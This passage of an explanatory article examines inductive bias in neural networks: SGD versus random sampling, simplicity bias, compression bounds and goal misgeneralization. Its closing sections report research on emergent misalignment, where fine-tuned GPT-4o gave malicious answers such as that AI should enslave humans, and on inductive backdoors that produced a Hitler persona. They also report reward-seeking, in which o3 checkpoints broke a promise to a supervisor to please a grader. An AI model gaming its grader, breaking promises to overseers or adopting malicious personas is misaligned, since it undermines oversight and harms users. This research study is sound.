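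An early test supported the hypothesis. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network a million times on 10,000 handwritten digits, labelled odd or even. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. They recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images and compared these labels with a million samples from an approximate Bayesian posterior, based on a formula for infinitely wide networks.

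There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images as odd or even, but the same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. For these labellings, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the samples. The researchers concluded that the prior is the main source of the network's inductive bias and that the optimizer makes a second-order difference.

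Agreement within a factor of ten is impressive when the probabilities span so many orders of magnitude. But if random sampling favored the grass rule 3 to 1, gradient descent could differ by a factor of ten and favor the animal rule 10 to 3. The comparison also relied on the infinite-width approximation, so it did not show what random weights do in a network of ordinary size.

### Guess and check

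In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew every weight of an ordinary network uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept only the networks that labelled all the training images correctly. This limited them to two categories and between 2 and 32 training images. Their network had more than 10,000 weights and could fit the training images perfectly while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, so a perfect fit did not guarantee accuracy on new images. Yet the randomly sampled networks were about as accurate on new images as those trained with SGD.

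Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its weights by a large number lowers the usual measure of error without changing any classification. For that comparison, the researchers therefore rescaled the weights and used only networks with similar errors after rescaling. In slides about the work, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this adjustment, because guessing mostly finds networks with higher errors.

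*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) showed that the starting weights had also limited SGD's accuracy. Weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large, so the network's outputs are large too. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, the measured error is close to zero and training almost stops. With 16 training images of zeros and sevens, SGD from these weights reached an average accuracy of 83.6%, against 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard choice of starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because the scale of the weights does not affect the classifications in this kind of network.

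Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks they had found by guessing, which already fitted every training image. Further training improved nearly all of these networks. Peleg and Hein attribute the gain to wider margins, a margin being the distance between an example and the boundary where the network's answer changes. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that linear classifiers show this tendency. If a straight boundary can separate the two categories, gradient descent approaches the one with the widest margin. The random start therefore eventually stops affecting the boundary, unlike in the linear model with squared error.

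Making networks wider helped SGD but did almost nothing for guess and check, and the chance that a random network would fit the training images stayed the same, so the optimizer seems to be responsible for the improvement. Making networks deeper lowered the accuracy of guess and check, and SGD either got worse too or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. Their results show that training can move a network well away from the typical solution, though the prior still matters.

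### More examples

Randomly sampled networks can also generalize better than trained ones. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training error and test performance. In four tasks, typical weight settings with low training error generally did better on new cases than networks trained with SGD, and the advantage was larger in narrower networks. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, by some of the same researchers, studies grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. It compares grokking to a liquid that cools so fast that it sets as glass. Gradient descent can reduce the error so quickly that it traps the network in a solution that generalizes badly.

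Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the results conflict because the datasets differed in size. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, and Yang and colleagues used more. To test this, Pakman and colleagues studied networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each set to 1 or −1, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten categories.

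Guessing would never have produced a solution for 600 images, so the researchers used the Wang–Landau algorithm. It moves through the possible weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It is less likely to accept a move to a combination it estimates to be common. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates give their relative volumes. The longest run took 645 hours.

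The table gives test accuracy on the MNIST digits. The first figure in each cell is for a typical random solution, and the second is for gradient descent.

| Network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| Deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| Wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |

For the base network, the gap fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase. The base network's gap also fell on photographs of clothing, from 27.1 points to 9.1. SGD was usually less accurate than gradient descent that used the full training set at each step, so the advantage over sampling does not seem to come from randomness in the steps.

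The trend is less clear than the shrinking gap suggests. For the base network, the typical random solution makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 digit images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grows. On the clothing photographs, the ratio falls from about 1.7 to 1.4. For the deeper network, the gap on digits widens from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600.

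The size of the dataset can't be the whole explanation either. Yang and colleagues used only 250 training images in their experiment with handwritten digits, yet typical solutions were more accurate (about 76%) than those found by SGD (about 68%). Pakman and colleagues used 300 images and found that gradient descent did clearly better. But the networks of Yang and colleagues had at most about 1,000 weights, or four for each training image, while the smallest of Pakman and colleagues' binary networks had about 250 for each image. The number of examples relative to the size of the network may therefore matter more than the number of examples alone.

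Another limitation, which Pakman and colleagues acknowledge, is that the weights can only be 1 or −1. A binary network can't use weights near zero to switch off unneeded units, so its random solutions may be worse than those of an ordinary network.

### Sampling around a trained model

Nobody can find a working large language model by picking all its weights at random, but Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried random guessing on models that had already been through pretraining, the long first stage of training. They made small random changes to all of a model's weights, scored thousands of these variants on a task, and let the best 50 vote on each answer. For models with up to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training that used the same amount of computation. Part of the gain came from formatting answers better. Useful variants were more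 common around larger models and far too rare to find around untrained ones.

So after pretraining, the choice of optimizer may matter little for the score on a given task. But gradient descent had already determined which neighbourhood the random changes explored. The variants that did best on one task often did worse on others, so two methods that reach the same score can still produce models that behave differently elsewhere.

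### Few deciding examples

Pakman and colleagues object to treating volume as a basic explanation of why networks generalize, because whether a solution generalizes well depends on the new cases as well as the training set. To predict how the cow classifier will label a cow on a road, we would need to know how much of the volume belongs to the animal rule and how much to the grass rule, and how far training departs from those proportions.

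In the experiments on images, the test images came from the same source as the training images, so each additional training image helped to exclude solutions that would fail the test. But photographs of cows on grass include no examples on which the two rules disagree, so for choosing between those rules the dataset is effectively empty. None of these experiments counted how often sampling and training end in each of two such rules. Still, the two methods showed large differences when there were few examples to narrow down the solutions, and in the linear model a change of units was enough to reverse the answer.

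For ambiguous data, the prior induced by random weights is only part of a trained network's effective prior. The rest comes from the optimizer, including its step size and when training stops.

In the linear model, a single deciding example can be enough to determine the weights. If the developer adds one photograph of a cow on tarmac, the only weights that fit every photograph are 1 for the animal score and 0 for the grass score, whatever the units. But if that photograph is one among 1,000, gradient descent corrects the balance of weight between the scores about 1,000 times more slowly than it learns to fit the typical photograph, or about 25,000 times more slowly if the grass score is multiplied by 10. A developer who stops training when the average error looks small will still have a classifier that relies on grass. A large network can also memorize the extra photograph and still apply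 the grass rule to photographs taken on other roads.

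## Does a simplicity bias explain why networks generalize?

Many neural networks could fit their training examples and still get most new cases wrong, yet trained networks usually do well on new cases from the same source. A popular explanation is that networks favour simple functions and that simple functions tend to be right. Experiments support the first claim for many kinds of network, on the measures of simplicity researchers have tried, but the second claim is harder to defend.

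### Networks that fit random labels

Much of the debate goes back to an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They randomly labelled the training photographs in CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of object. Stochastic gradient descent, with the same settings as with the true labels, still found weights that fitted every random label. On new photographs the error rate was about 90%, the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same networks fitted the training photographs and also did well on new ones.

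Classical learning theory explains good performance by limits on a learner's capacity, which is roughly how flexibly its class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. A large network's capacity is far too high for the theory's guarantees, but training might reach only a small part of what the network can represent. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the random labels count against this idea, because a learner confined to a small class of functions could not have fitted them.

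Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual techniques for keeping networks simple, such as penalties on large weights. The networks did only slightly worse on new photographs. So the networks must generalize because of which function training selects from the many that fit the training data.

### A large class with a preference

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this is unique to neural networks. A learner can choose from a very large class of functions and still generalize if it has a "soft" bias, which favours some functions without excluding the others. Wilson's main example is a polynomial with a penalty on its coefficients that grows steeply for higher powers of x.

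Suppose such a learner sees that y equals x at −1, 0 and 1. The function x³ has the same values at these points, and so does any mixture w₁x + w₃x³ in which the two weights add up to 1. If the penalty is

100w₁² + 1,000,000w₃²

then the best mixture has w₁ ≈ 0.9999, and the prediction at x = 2 is almost exactly 2. If a fourth observation gives 8 at that point, the learner switches to x³. With enough powers of x, it could also fit random numbers. Wilson shows a polynomial of degree 150 that describes structured data reasonably well and can still fit pure noise perfectly.

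A Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that puts a prior directly on functions, also reproduces the results of the experiment with altered labels. It fits all the training labels, and its accuracy on new photographs falls steadily as the fraction of wrong labels increases.

Mingard and colleagues likewise attribute their results to both structure in the data and a bias towards simple functions. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2024), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that this match between the data and the bias exists across very different kinds of data.

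### Do real data and networks share a bias?

Part of their evidence comes from compression. Suppose 10,000 photographs are each labelled "cow" or "no cow". Writing the labels out takes 10,000 bits. With a classifier that gives each correct label a probability of 0.99, they can be encoded in about 145 bits, plus the size of the classifier's own compressed file. Random labels almost never allow such savings. The chance that 10,000 random bits have a description even 100 bits shorter is less than one in 10^29.

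Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several image datasets and most of the tabular datasets they tried. This is strong evidence against the assumption behind Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, that all labellings are equally likely.

They also gave tables of data to convolutional networks, which are designed for pictures and treat neighbouring pixels as related. They turned each row, such as the details of a flight that might be delayed, into a small picture with one pixel per column. The networks predicted well even though the arrangement of the pixels meant nothing. Guarantees based on the networks' compressed size accounted for most of their accuracy.

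Goldblum and colleagues tested language models on number sequences generated by short formulas, which combined the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell roughly exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. That could reflect GPT-3's training text, since people often write down simple sequences. But untrained copies of GPT-2 also favoured simplicity in a narrower test, which measured the complexity of a ten-symbol sequence by the length of its repeating block. Trained copies favoured short blocks more strongly.

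Repetition is only one kind of simplicity. The digits of π can be generated by a short program but never settle into a repeating block. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that standard transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input, so they cannot carry out many algorithms that are short to write down. These experiments support the claim that networks are biased towards some simple functions, but not the stronger claim that they are biased towards all short programs.

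### What the compression bounds prove

Wilson connects simplicity to accuracy with a theorem. Suppose someone gives every function h in a list a weight P(h) before seeing the data, and the weights add up to at most one. With n independent examples and a probability of at least 1 − δ, every function on the list satisfies

error on new cases ≤ training error + √([ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2n)

The proof starts with a bound for any one function: the chance that its training error is more than ε below its true error rate is at most exp(−2nε²). We choose ε for each function so that this bound equals δP(h). Adding up the bounds for all the functions gives at most δ.

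If a function compresses to K bits, we can set P(h) to 2^(−K). A network that makes no mistakes on 50,000 training images and compresses to 4,000 bits then has an error rate below about 17%, with 95% confidence. Random labels from ten categories take about 166,000 bits to record, so the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. The theorem therefore distinguishes real labels from random ones, as a good explanation should. Wilson cites an actual bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

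Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this does not prove that simple functions generalize, because such a bound depends on a prior and is tight only if functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under that prior. The proof above works for any weights fixed in advance, whether or not they favour simple functions. If somebody gave short codes to a thousand convoluted functions and one of them fitted the data, its guarantee would be just as strong. Short descriptions help because there are few of them, but the claim that a function with a short description will fit is an assumption about the data.

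In the polynomial example, the prediction depends on how the input is described. Suppose another statistician records the cube of each input, u = x³, instead of x. At −1, 0 and 1, u and x are equal, so the training data look the same. But the same penalty, applied to powers of u, favours y = u, which means y = x³, and the prediction at x = 2 changes from about 2 to about 8.

Sterkenburg and colleagues contrast this with capacity, which is a property of a whole class and does not depend on how we describe its members. Capacity also differs from the number of parameters. The curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but infinite capacity.

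The two kinds of guarantee differ less than they seem to. Neither ensures that any function will fit the data well, and Sterkenburg and colleagues themselves describe Wilson's theorem as essentially a version of a classical result that penalizes complexity. But someone who chooses a small class of functions knows before training how large the gap between training error and true error can be. With a compression bound, the limit on that gap depends on how much the trained network can be compressed, which is known only after training.

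Noisy labels cause a further difficulty. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 cow labels are wrong at random. A network that fits every label has in effect recorded which ones are wrong, which takes about 23,000 bits, so it has not learned a simple function. The compression bound on its error rate is then at least 40%, even if it does much better on new photographs. For linear models and some simplified networks, Peter Bartlett and colleagues describe the solution as a simple part that predicts well plus a "spiky" part that fits the noise and does little harm elsewhere. A simplicity explanation of this case has to apply to the simple part alone and also explain why the spiky part does little harm.

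### Why would the simple function be right?

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to fill this gap. The boldest is to say that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen, for example, proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. But simple laws of physics do not guarantee a short rule for telling cats from dogs. We also can't infer from the success of machine learning that the world is simple and then use that simplicity to explain the success.

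Another possibility is that people make datasets simple when they choose what to photograph, which pictures to keep and which categories to use. These choices may leave patterns that a network can find easily. This explanation fits curated image collections better than internet text, which developers sort much less. Some of the patterns may also hold only in the dataset, such as grass under every cow.

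The most modest approach is to look for assumptions that hold in particular fields. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that networks succeed on photographs because real images have characteristic statistical patterns, including correlations among many pixels, that deep networks exploit well. Teney and others reported in 2025 that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, including learning from tabular data. This need not contradict the results of Goldblum and colleagues, because a network can do much better than chance on tabular data and still do worse than another method.

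The local approach seems the most promising of the three because researchers can check it one kind of data at a time. But it offers no general principle, and the word "simple" may then add nothing to the explanation.

### Do networks approximate Solomonoff's method?

*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) defends the more ambitious hypothesis that deep learning works because it is a practical way of searching for simple programs that explain the data, much as Solomonoff's method would. Some of the best evidence comes from looking inside trained networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network added numbers that wrap around after 112, as hours do on a clock. The network first memorized its examples, but later learned to represent numbers as angles and combine them with trigonometry, a method that also worked for sums it had never seen.

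In the discussion below the post, Furman agrees that good performance requires both a network with a simplicity bias and real tasks that have simple solutions. Furman also accepts that the second requirement, which is a fact about the world, still needs an explanation. The hypothesis therefore does not close the gap that Sterkenburg and colleagues identify.

One commenter asked how a universal bias could fully explain generalization when architecture also affects it, as does data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, such as mirror images. The commenter suggested that the constant in Kolmogorov complexity theory might matter more when data are scarce. If we treat two architectures as reference machines with a 1,000-bit translator between them, the difference in their average log loss is negligible over a million examples, but over 1,000 it could be a whole bit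 per example, as much as a learner loses by guessing between two labels. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with architecture being important, but the "universal" bias determines little when few examples are available to decide the question.

Gradient descent also has trouble with some very simple rules. Suppose each input has 100 bits, and the correct output is 1 when an odd number of ten particular bits are ones. Specifying which ten matter takes only about 44 bits of information. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining possibilities, so a Bayesian learner that considers all such rules would need roughly 50 examples. According to another commenter, networks learn rules of this kind in a time that grows roughly as n^k, for k relevant bits out of n, which here is 100^10, or 10^20.

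Furman adds the example of pseudorandom functions, which have short programs but outputs that no efficient method can distinguish from random ones. An ideal Bayesian learner could find these functions, but training that finishes in a reasonable time could not. If networks approximate Solomonoff's method, they do so only for programs that gradient descent can find.

Ebtekar and colleagues say there is evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff's method. They point out that wide networks are biased towards functions that narrow networks can compute, and that writing out intermediate steps brings transformers closer to universal computers. They also cite Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, who trained a network on the outputs of random programs so that it would approximate Solomonoff's predictions on new sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the training data cannot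 alone explain the network's success, since even these data allow any behaviour on unseen inputs. But they leave open whether the bias of networks extends to all short programs, and how it affects practical training.

They also question Goldblum and colleagues' explanation, asking "low complexity relative to what, and why". Their own answer, the theorem about accessible predictors, does not assume that the world is simple. The theorem gives a good reason to want a learner like their ideal one, though it does not guarantee accurate predictions. It helps explain the success of actual networks only to the extent that those networks resemble the ideal learner.

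### Evidence that could separate the explanations

To test whether networks approximate Solomonoff's method, one could choose a programming language in advance, generate tasks from short programs in it, and measure how many examples networks need to learn each task. If the approximation is close, program length should predict this number even for tasks unlike images or text. The rule about ten bits is a counterexample to the strongest version of this hypothesis. A weaker version could be right if program length predicts the number well among tasks that gradient descent can learn in a reasonable time.

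Researchers could also use a short program to shuffle the pixels of every photograph in the same way. The correct rule would be only slightly longer, since it could begin by undoing the shuffle, but the shuffle would separate neighbouring pixels. If convolutional networks then needed many more examples, their success on ordinary photographs would depend on the arrangement of pixels as well as the length of the rule. Researchers could measure how much people's choices contribute by comparing selected photographs with ones that automatic cameras take at random times and places.

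Ambiguous training data would test whether a simplicity explanation can make predictions. If a classifier's training photos show cows only on grass, it could learn to detect either the animal or the grass. Anyone defending the simplicity explanation would have to say before training which rule is simpler, and in what language. The grass rule is probably shorter in a language of colours and textures, but the animal rule may be shorter in one that already has a word for "cow". If the defender chooses the language only after seeing which rule the network learned, the explanation will fit either result.

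## Which rule do trained models pick when the data fit several?

Researchers can tell which rule a model learned by training it on data that fit two rules and then testing it on cases where the rules disagree. Many explain the results by saying the model picked the simpler rule. That counts as a prediction only if they ranked the rules by simplicity before seeing the results, and each rule is often simpler than the other by some reasonable measure.

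### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour so that it earns more reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

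An agent that runs right will often touch the coin by accident, so its coin count can be misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that only cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to stay alive.

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn goals that are easier than the intended one, because they depend on simpler features or give more frequent feedback. They did not measure how simple the two goals, "go right" and "go to the coin", were. "Go right" is simpler in that the agent does not have to recognise a coin. But "go to the coin" completely describes what earned the reward, and it is probably shorter in the game's own code.

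The agent also had a critic, a second part that estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin didn't noticeably change them. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. So the same training taught the critic to assign high value to the wall and the other part of the agent to move right. A single ranking of the possible goals by simplicity can explain both results only if it also takes into account the two parts' different jobs.

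### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of the cases where the red line didn't block the way to it. Colour is arguably simpler than shape, since a single pixel is enough to detect it.

However, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually influenced agents' choices more than colour did in similar mazes. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of other objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, had already trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the first maze. They traced the preference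 for colour to agents that detected the goal through one arbitrarily chosen colour channel of the image. Retraining an agent with a different random seed, which determines all the random choices in training, could change its preference.

Brown and Young could still predict a good deal about their agents using a model with no general measure of simplicity. The model gives each colour and shape a value, and an agent tends to choose the object whose features have the higher total value. Training on a goal raises the values of the goal's features until their total reaches a fixed level, and some features gain value faster than others.

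Suppose the fixed level is 5 and shapes gain value four times as fast as colours. An agent trained on red crosses assigns a value of 4 to crosses and 1 to red. If it then trains on black crosses, crosses already supply 4 of the 5. The missing 1 again divides four to one, so crosses rise to 4.8 and black gets only 0.2. The model therefore predicts that the agent will prefer a red ring to a black one, although its latest training rewarded it only for reaching black objects. In the linear cow classifier, the score with the larger scale was also learned faster and received most of the credit.

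The real agents showed both effects. They kept values from the first stage of training, and features they already valued made it harder for them to learn to value new ones. Brown and Young's model, fitted only to agents trained on a single goal, also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals in turn. A version that ignored the order of the two goals did almost as well, so the model may not fully capture the effects of order.

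This is a real prediction, since the model used no data from agents with two stages of training. But the rates at which features gain value came from observing similar agents' choices, not from a definition of simplicity, and they might be different for another kind of network.

### Word order or grammar?

To turn "The zebra does chuckle" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front. A learner who has seen only sentences like this could have learned to move either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules produce different questions from "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?"

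In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained neural networks only on questions that fit both rules, then tested them on questions where the rules give different results. Most of the networks were recurrent, which means they read a sentence one word at a time and update a stored summary of it. The researchers tried three kinds of recurrent unit: simple recurrent networks (SRNs), gated recurrent units (GRUs) and long short-term memory units (LSTMs). They also varied the attention mechanism, which lets a network look back at earlier words while it writes its output. They trained 100 copies of each design with different random seeds. The table shows how often the median copy moved the main clause's auxiliary.

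| Unit | No attention | Attention by location | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

With attention by location, GRUs and LSTMs favoured different rules, although engineers often treat them as interchangeable. One reason seems to be that a GRU keeps its stored values between −1 and 1, while some of an LSTM's can keep growing, which helps it to count words. When the researchers put the same limits on the LSTM, its figure rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the limits from the GRU lowered its figure from 78% to 54%. Random seeds also mattered, as the figures for copies of the SRN with attention by content ranged from 17% to 90%.

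A preference for grammatical rules in general should also show up in other tasks. The researchers therefore trained networks to put sentences into the present tense. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims" if it agrees with its subject, but "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun. Every recurrent design that could do the task made the verb agree with the nearest noun, including those that had moved the correct auxiliary.

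Only one design followed grammar in both tasks, with medians of 99% and 94%. It followed each sentence's correct parse tree, a diagram of how the words group into phrases, in its calculations. When the researchers gave it trees that grouped the words incorrectly, the figures fell to 5% and 7%. The network's structure did not force it to follow grammar, because it could also learn the word-order rules when the training examples clearly supported them.

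It is hard to say which rule is simpler, because "move the first auxiliary" is short for a learner that counts words, while "move the main auxiliary" is short for one that already groups words into phrases. McCoy and colleagues note that earlier researchers had used a bias for simplicity to explain why people learn the grammatical rule. Such a bias could also explain why most of the recurrent networks learned the other one. Designing a network to process sentences hierarchically did not guarantee that it would learn the grammatical rule either. In their tests, an LSTM modified for that purpose moved the main auxiliary only 5% of the time.

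### The same training with a different seed

The variation between seeds is even more striking in a language model that had already learned from a large amount of text. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned (further trained) Google's BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs used the same pretrained model and the same examples, and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the examples.

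On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. A second test included pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The first sentence does not imply the second, but a model will label it as implied if it has learned to do so whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. On pairs of this kind, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

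The two rules, the data and the network design were the same in every run, so no measure of the rules' simplicity can explain why the runs differed. Such a measure could at most predict how many runs would end with each rule. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later researchers found the models that used grammar and those that relied on shared words in separate regions of low error.

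The training software and the size of the model also affected which rule the model picked. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) fine-tuned the 110-million-weight version of BERT with two different training programs. Average scores on the standard test were nearly the same, 83.7% and 84%, but on the test that separates the rules, where guessing gets 50%, they were 54% and 69%. A version of BERT with 340 million weights scored 72% and 78% on that test. The larger model relied less on the shortcut about shared words, even though that rule takes no longer to state for a large model than for a small one.

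### Predicting when a network will switch

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested a measure of simplicity that makes numerical predictions. It is a two-part code, which counts the bits needed to describe a rule and then the bits needed to record the training labels with the rule's help:

total bits = L(rule) + N × (average bits per label)

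Here L(rule) is the length of the rule's description and N is the number of training examples. The description counts once, while the cost of the labels grows with the data. A learner that minimizes the total will therefore start with a simple, less accurate rule and switch to a complex, more accurate one when

N = (extra bits to describe the complex rule) / (bits it saves per label)

The test used pictures of handwritten digits, and the task was to say whether a digit was 5 or more. In one setup, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour matched the label three times out of four. A network that predicts from colour still needs about 0.81 bits to record each label, while one that reads the digits perfectly needs none. If the shape rule took 2,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule, the learner would switch to shape at about 2,500 examples.

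In another setup, the researchers changed 15% of the labels so that shape matched the label only 85% of the time. Each colour now appeared equally often with either label, so colour alone didn't help. A column of 32 pixels at the edge of each picture held one of 100 patterns, which showed which label the colour stood for. A network that memorized the patterns could get every label right. The theory predicted that networks would rely on shape at first and switch to the patterns when there was enough data.

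The researchers needed a length for each rule, but nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program that computes it. So they trained the network on more and more pictures in which only one feature was informative. At each stage, they measured how much worse its predictions for new pictures were than at the end, and they added up these differences. On this measure, a rule is simple if the network needs few examples to learn it.

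They then trained new networks on pictures with all the features and looked for the number of examples at which the main feature changed. To measure how much a network relied on a feature, they shuffled that feature among the test pictures and recorded how far accuracy fell. Across setups that varied in noise and number of patterns, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Unlike the idealized learner, which switches all at once, the networks switched gradually.

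The formula has no constants that the researchers could adjust to match the observed switches, so predicting them is a much stronger test than explaining them afterwards. However, the researchers chose the candidate features themselves and obtained the lengths by training the same kind of network on each feature separately. The measure predicts what a network will do when features compete from how quickly it learns each one alone, but it does not explain why the network learns colours faster than shapes.

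Program length might have predicted the opposite in the second setup. Listing all 100 patterns takes at most 3,200 bits, or 400 characters of text, and a program that reads handwriting is probably longer. The patterns also allow perfect predictions, so a learner that favored short programs would have little reason to rely on shape first. The networks did rely on shape first, as the researchers' own measure predicted.

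In both setups, one rule predicted the labels better than the other. If two rules predict the labels equally well, as with the cows on grass, the complex rule saves nothing per label, so by the formula the learner keeps the rule with the shorter description however much data it sees. Marty and colleagues did not test this kind of tie.

### Narrow training with broad effects

When a large language model is fine-tuned, its inductive bias includes what it learned from the large amount of text it was already trained on. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains a security flaw without mentioning it. These examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "act maliciously". On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious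 answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident, and a preregistered survey found that experts had not predicted it. There were reasonable arguments for expecting either rule. "Act maliciously" is a shorter description than "act maliciously when writing code", but the narrow rule changes far fewer of the model's answers, so it is simpler by that measure.

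In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied models that became broadly malicious after training on narrow data such as bad medical advice. To get a model that misbehaved only on the narrow subject, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. They then measured how the broad and narrow solutions differed. For a change of the same size inside the model, the broad solution fitted the training data better, and it was also less affected by random disturbances.

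This resembles the linear model in which gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit. If the broad solution needs a smaller change, ordinary training should tend to find it. But the researchers made these measurements to explain a result they already knew. To make a prediction, someone would have to take the measurements on a new dataset before checking how an ordinary fine-tuned model behaves. Even then, the measurements require a trained example of each solution, so someone has to think of the broad rule first.

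In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. In other conversations, it then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and mentioned the electric telegraph as a recent invention. They trained another model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's, such as a liking for Wagner, and it took on Hitler's persona.

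The assumption that it is the nineteenth century accounts for all the names in the bird result, so in hindsight the result looks like a preference for simplicity. The assumption that the speaker is using an old bird book also accounts for them, and it too takes only a few words to state, but it would leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. Predicting the result from simplicity would therefore require knowing how easily this particular model can represent each assumption.

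### Does reinforcement learning favour pleasing the grader?

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, the training fits both the rule "do what the developers want" and the rule "do what the grader rewards". A model that follows the second rule is called a reward-seeker.

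Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these rules by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. The documents describe only what each party wants, so the model cannot copy the behaviour of an AI in them. The documents have to mention both parties because a model that learns only the grader's preference may assume that the leadership shares it.

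The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then needed that tool to finish the task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and by about 2 in the early one.

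Other tests covered harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while the outcomes of conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed little. The growth was clear on short programming problems but smaller and less certain on some other tasks.

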